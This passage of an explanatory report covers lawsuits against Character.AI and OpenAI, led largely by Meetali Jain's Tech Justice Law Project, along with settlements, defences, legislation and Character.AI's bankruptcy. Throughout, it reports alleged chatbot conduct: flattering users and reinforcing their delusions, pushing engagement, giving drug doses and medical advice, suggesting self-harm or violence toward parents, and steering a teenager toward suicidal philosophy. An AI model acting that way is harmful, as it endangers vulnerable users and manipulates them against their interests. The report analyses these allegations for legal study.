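Opponents also dispute the fallback argument. A September 2025 post on The Volokh Conspiracy (Reason, 2025) argues that a video game's features are all part of the design of a speech product, so the First Amendment presumptively protects them. FIRE cited *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), in which a federal court in Illinois rejected the claim that game companies could fix allegedly harmful features without changing any content. The judge compared requiring such fixes to forbidding authors to end chapters on cliffhangers.

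The comparison works well against Garcia's complaint about human mannerisms, which are a matter of style, but not against her complaint about age checks. The fallback would probably have saved part of her case, but not the claims that depended on how the characters talked.

### The request for an early appeal

A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss in federal court normally must wait until the case ends to appeal. As FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, the trial judge can allow an earlier, or interlocutory, appeal if it concerns a controlling and debatable point of law and might significantly speed up the case. Character Technologies asked for this permission in June 2025, and Google joined the request. Google also sought an early appeal on the aiding-and-abetting claim, and NetChoice supported that request too.

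Four groups of outsiders offered briefs supporting an appeal on the speech question: FIRE; the Center for Democracy & Technology with the Electronic Frontier Foundation; Bambauer with Eugene Volokh, the law professor who founded The Volokh Conspiracy; and the industry groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress. Conway did not accept any of the briefs. *Judge Won’t Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (Mealey's, 2025) reported that she found such briefs unhelpful in deciding whether to allow the appeal.

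News that Conway had refused the appeal itself came a week later. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would go forward even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals court would have to analyse Garcia's factual allegations, which is not what early appeals are for.

According to a student who read the filings, writing in BASIS Independent's *Week 2.5* (2026), Conway relied on Garcia's argument that she was challenging the app's design features, which would call for intermediate scrutiny. The student adds that the parties would still have had to litigate which level of scrutiny applied and whether any First Amendment exception covered the case. The student was unconvinced by the distinction between design and content, because retraining an LLM changes what it writes.

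FIRE had argued that a ruling for the company might end the whole case. But the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which took no position on who should win, had conceded that protecting chatbot output would not settle the level of scrutiny or rule out liability. If they were right, Conway was also right that an appeal would not end the case. Her refusal still had the drawback of leaving the constitutional question with a single trial judge who had given it only a few pages.

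### The settlement

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court they had settled. Duffy reported for CNN, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, that the agreement covered Character Technologies, both founders and Google, and that the defendants had settled four other cases too. Fortune (2026) described it as an agreement "in principle", meaning the parties had not yet finalized the terms. The parties did not disclose what the families would receive.

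Conway dismissed the case the same day. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the parties had 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. In a statement published by Legal Newsline, the Social Media Victims Law Center, Jain's co-counsel, said that the families and Character.AI would keep working together "in the months and years to come".

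A dispute over legal fees followed in February, when the Florida firm Newsome Law claimed a share of any money Garcia and Sewell's father received, saying that one of its salaried lawyers had worked on the case. Garcia's side asked the court to strike the claim. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* still called the settlement "pending" on 24 February.

The 90 days ran out in early April. In an order on the fee dispute, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida described the case as settled, dismissed and closed. Nothing in the order suggests that anyone reopened the case, but the order does not establish that the parties signed a final agreement or that the defendants paid.

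### What the order is worth as precedent

Jain's word "precedent" is accurate only in a loose sense. Lawyers distinguish binding precedent, which a court must follow, from persuasive authority, which it may follow if it finds the reasoning convincing. A federal appeals court's decisions bind the trial courts beneath it. A federal trial judge's decision does not bind even the same judge in a different case, as the Supreme Court observed in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011).

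Conway's order is even weaker on the speech question because she could have revised it at any time before final judgment and expressly left the main issue undecided. The settlement did not erase the order, so lawyers can still cite it. Plaintiffs can use it to show that a chatbot company must explain why its output is speech. Companies can cite the less noticed holding that they may assert their users' rights, which Conway decided without reservation.

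FIRE worried that early rulings on a new technology can shape the law for decades, as *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) did. That decision gave internet companies broad immunity for what their users post, and hundreds of courts later followed it. But *Zeran* had authority because a federal appeals court had reached a definite conclusion, and no appeals court ruled in *Garcia*. Critics still disputed the *Garcia* order after the case had closed, including the technology policy group TechFreedom in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), and lawyers in later chatbot cases had to argue the speech question again.

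## What has Jain argued and campaigned for beyond the Garcia case?

Jain and TJL brought many of those later cases, mostly against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They have also backed legislation and studied what changes courts should order chatbot companies to make.

### Her general argument

Jain calls chatbots "social media on steroids", and told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the harm they do is more severe and happens much faster. In the New York Times article that The Star reprinted, she said the "original sin" was letting companies launch these products without proper safety testing and oversight.

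Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* adds the principle that if conduct would be "illegal, exploitative, or dangerous" for a human, the law should not excuse it just because software was involved. This makes sense for conduct the law already forbids, such as practising medicine without a licence. It is less persuasive for exploitative or dangerous conduct, much of which is legal between people. A friend who flatters someone and agrees with their delusions may do great harm without breaking any law.

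The principle also fits awkwardly with product liability, because it compares a chatbot to a person who behaves badly, while a product claim compares it to a badly designed appliance. Lawyers can argue both in the same suit, as TJL does, but comparing a chatbot to a person makes it easier for a company to reply that the chatbot's words are speech.

### The people who contacted TJL

Jain estimated that by July 2026 around 250 people had contacted TJL about harm they blamed on chatbots. They described self-harm, suicide, emotional dependency, lost sleep, withdrawal from other people, and delusions. Some believed they were in a romance with the chatbot, while others believed they were close to a scientific breakthrough or had a spiritual mission. Jain said use usually began with ordinary requests, such as dinner plans, and could reach 10 to 16 hours a day. About 80% of those who asked for help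 were men.

Reports like these can reveal harms that researchers should study, and similar accounts from people who do not know each other deserve attention. They cannot show how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many users had the same trouble and never wrote to a lawyer. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. The reports also cannot show how many of the 250 would have become ill anyway.

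The figure for men has the same weakness. Men may be more vulnerable, but they may also use chatbots more heavily or be more likely to call a lawyer. The Bureau's summary that chatbot addiction is "especially prevalent among boys and men" goes further than Jain's figure supports.

Calvert (2026) noted in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that OpenAI has called conversations that suggest psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking "extremely rare". That is the company's own assessment, and even a tiny share of 700 million people is a large number.

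### From Character.AI to OpenAI

TJL's next case was also against Character Technologies. In December 2024, two Texas families sued over alleged harm to children aged 11 and 17. According to *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son’s suicide* (Nolan, 2025), the families alleged that a chatbot told one of the children to self-harm and suggested that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The case went to arbitration, a private process with no jury and usually no published decision, so it did little to develop the law.

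In November 2025, TJL and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four were over deaths, and three were on behalf of survivors. One of them, Jacob Irwin, is a 31-year-old cybersecurity professional from Wisconsin. According to Jain, ChatGPT assured him that he had discovered a theory for bending time, even though he repeatedly doubted it, and he was later held involuntarily in medical and mental health facilities.

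The lawyers described the alleged defects in a petition attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). They said ChatGPT remembered intimate details from earlier conversations, imitated human empathy, flattered users and agreed with them, pushed them to keep talking, and was available at all hours.

These claims are harder to separate from the content of the conversations than some of Garcia's were. Garcia's clearest design claim was about the lack of age checks, and that claim would not help an adult like Irwin. The memory feature is plainly part of the design, but a chatbot can flatter a user only through what it writes.

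### The Nelson case and unlicensed medicine

Sam Nelson, a student at the University of California, Merced, died in May 2025 after asking ChatGPT for advice about drugs. According to The Star, the chatbot at first refused to answer and told him to see a professional, but over time it began giving him dosages suited to his weight.

Jain contacted his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, after she told her story to the news site SFGate. Turner-Scott and her husband were reluctant to sue. Jain argued that publicity had not made OpenAI change course but that a lawsuit could. The couple sued in May 2026.

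They make the usual product claims, including that OpenAI rushed out its GPT-4o model without proper testing. They also allege that OpenAI practised medicine without authorisation. That claim should depend on whether the company, through ChatGPT, did something that the law reserves for licensed professionals, not on whether ChatGPT is a product or whether OpenAI could have designed it more safely.

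Plaintiffs in a product case try to show that they are challenging the chatbot's design and not its words, whereas in a case about unlicensed medicine the alleged wrong is what the chatbot said. OpenAI could reply that books and websites also give information about drugs. The family's best answer is that a book does not calculate a dose for one reader or respond to what he has just taken.

The medical claim has its own difficulties. States usually enforce licensing laws themselves, so a family needs a legal basis for suing over a violation. To win damages, the family must also show that the advice contributed to the death.

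The family also wants the court to pause ChatGPT Health, a service that lets users upload medical records and get personalised advice. Nelson had used ordinary ChatGPT, and OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health after his death. A pause might protect other people, but they could still ask the ordinary chatbot the same questions. OpenAI said it had kept improving its safeguards and that the version Nelson used was no longer available.

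Another firm made this kind of argument before TJL, accusing OpenAI in December 2025 of practising psychology without a licence in the federal case *Lyons v. OpenAI*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a later suit by parents who allege that ChatGPT planned how their daughter should reduce her anti-seizure medication.

### The suits of June to October 2026

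TJL and its co-counsel kept filing through the summer and autumn:

- In June, a mother sued over her daughter's suicide, alleging that ChatGPT put engagement ahead of responding to suicide threats.
- On 1 July, Michael Lines sued after surviving a suicide attempt. According to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, he has bipolar disorder and alleges that the chatbot drove him deeper into his delusions.
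- Later in July, a pastor alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from getting medical care for life-threatening blood clots. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* adds that it often mixed its medical advice with spiritual guidance.
- In October, TJL announced three more suits. Two are for adults, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis. The third is over the suicide of Mathias Habib, who was 15.

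The October suits also include claims of manslaughter and aiding suicide, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). Both are crimes in California, but the suits are civil, so nobody faces prosecution in them.

The Habib case may be the hardest of these to fit into product law. His family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT steered him towards philosophy without his asking, and that these conversations left him believing that life was suffering and that dying would free him. This allegation concerns ideas, which courts have generally refused to treat as products. The lawyers' claim that ChatGPT's safeguards were too weak for a 15-year-old is stronger, because OpenAI could have restricted what minors could use without deciding which philosophy was dangerous.

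In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted four new TJL suits that week, one more than TJL announced, in addition to a dozen earlier ones in California. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI that week. Their main allegation, that the company made unfounded claims about safety, does not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product.

### OpenAI's defences

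As of May 2026, OpenAI had formally answered only one of these suits, *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which it raised three defences. The law firm Edelson represents the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after discussing it at length with ChatGPT.

OpenAI's first argument was that ChatGPT did not cause his death. The company pointed to problems he already had and said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis lines, people he trusted and other help more than 100 times. That is substantial evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards did something. The same evidence could also help the parents, who can argue that the system repeatedly detected the danger and still let the conversations continue.

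OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, as Character Technologies had argued about its app.

Its third defence was that an order stopping ChatGPT from discussing self-harm, which the parents had demanded, would violate the First Amendment. This is narrower than Character Technologies' argument that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims, and more convincing, because an order banning a subject plainly regulates content. The defence would be less effective against a demand for age checks.

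Eric Goldman thought OpenAI's defences had merit. Like some critics of Conway's order, he treats the people who build a chatbot as the speakers, and he compared them to book authors. Calvert, who also believes the First Amendment protects chatbot output, warned that this protection would probably defeat most injury claims unless plaintiffs could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence.

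### The coordinated cases in California

California can assign similar cases from different counties to one judge. TJL and its co-counsel asked for this in November 2025, arguing that it would save effort and prevent inconsistent rulings. OpenAI supported the request, but Adam Raine's father and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another case, opposed it.

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request for twelve cases, including *Raine*. He paused them until a coordinating judge took over, and the pause also stopped any challenge to the complaints. The state's Judicial Council then agreed to coordinate an initial ten, according to Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026). TJL expected its October suits to join them.

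The proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, but the name doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is legally a product. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software-based service". OpenAI might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects internet companies from many claims over other people's content. That defence seems weaker for a chatbot than for a social network, because the company's own model writes the replies.

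National Law Review raises a further problem for the plaintiffs. Design cases often depend on whether a safer design was feasible, but developers don't program an LLM's individual sentences and cannot fully explain why it produces them. This makes it harder to prove that a different model would have given a safer answer. The difficulty matters less for safeguards outside the model, such as age checks or a rule that ends a dangerous conversation.

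### What other courts have decided

The California cases do not yet seem to have produced a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its output is speech. The plaintiffs in *Lyons*, which TJL did not bring, allege that ChatGPT reinforced the paranoid delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself. That case has not resolved either question.

OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because of a state case over the mother's death, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he doubted that the state case would resolve every issue about the man's suicide. A failure-to-warn claim, for example, depends on which risks a company knew about, and the risk of suicide differs from the risk of violence towards others. State and federal judges may therefore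 answer the larger questions separately, and perhaps differently.

An earlier answer could come from Florida, where a widow sued OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University. Mealey's reported in October that OpenAI had asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT's communications cannot be subject to product liability or are constitutionally protected. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers her reply. TJL is not known to be involved, but a ruling would test Conway's reasoning under the same state's law.

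Plaintiffs have had more success against social media companies. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, as SCOCAblog reported. In August, a federal judge said that algorithms that predict which posts will interest a user are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. Both decisions give limited support to Jain's comparison between chatbots and social media, because a finding of negligence does not establish that an app is a product, and choosing which posts to show is different from writing a reply.

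### Legislation and remedies

On 1 October 2025, TJL endorsed the AI LEAD Act, a bill by Democratic Senator Dick Durbin and Republican Senator Josh Hawley. The bill would apply product liability law to AI systems and let people harmed by them sue developers under federal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. If Congress passed it, plaintiffs would no longer depend on each state's definition of a product. They would still have to prove causation, and companies could still raise the First Amendment, which Congress cannot override by statute.

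Two of TJL's clients, Garcia and a mother using the name Jane Doe, testified at a US Senate hearing in September 2025. TJL also welcomed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry that month into how seven AI companies' chatbots affect children.

In May 2026, TJL published *Designing Technology Remedies*, which it calls an evidence-based framework, with lessons for litigation over social media and chatbots. Remedies other than money matter to Jain's strategy because damages can compensate a family without changing the product. Her side has asked courts for both money and product changes, including warnings and filters in Garcia's case and a pause of ChatGPT Health in Nelson's.

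### Digital likeness

The chatbots that imitated Sewell led TJL into a different area of law. Nolan found that they sent automated messages such as "help me" and "his AI gf broke up with him". When Jain asked one how it felt about Sewell's family missing him, it replied that it missed them too, but could help more people "in this consciousness".

Character.AI said that the bots broke its rules and that it had removed them. It also said that users created hundreds of thousands of characters a day and that it was extending its blocklist to prevent similar bots. The BBC had earlier found bots on the app that imitated two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

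A product claim does not fit this harm well, because it injures the person imitated, or their family, rather than the user. Garcia's lawyers described the harm as a loss of control over people's identities. On 8 October 2025, Jain, TJL's policy counsel Melodi Dinçer and Garcia testified before a Georgia state senate committee studying AI's effects on children and the protection of digital likeness. TJL now lists digital likeness among its main issues.

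### Character.AI's limit on minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit those chats to two hours a day, then gradually less. The company was not shutting minors out altogether, although Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on Character.AI’s New Age Restriction* describes the change as raising the minimum age to 18. Character.AI told Fortune (2025) that it was building a separate version in which teenagers could make videos, stories and streams with characters.

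Jain welcomed the change as "a good first step" that the company should have taken before launch. She objected that the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect privacy while doing so. She also worried about the effect of suddenly cutting off young users who had become emotionally dependent on the characters. Her broadest criticism was that an age limit would leave the features that create such dependency in place for adults, which is consistent with her later suits on behalf of adults.

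The lawsuit deserves some of the credit, but it is impossible to say how much. No court ordered the change, which Character.AI announced a year after Garcia sued and five months after Conway let most of her claims proceed. During those five months, the Senate held its hearing, the Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry, more families sued, and California enacted a law requiring chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content. Character.AI cited questions from regulators, and TJL's statement lists state investigations and newer lawsuits alongside Garcia's. The case probably contributed through the threat of damages and by making Garcia a prominent witness.

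It is uncertain whether the limit will last. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The company planned to auction user data that included chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts, and 42 attorneys general objected (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). By 3 December it had chosen a $24.7 million bid for the app, its models and 21 million user accounts, as The News International (2026) reported. The sale still had to go before the bankruptcy court that month.
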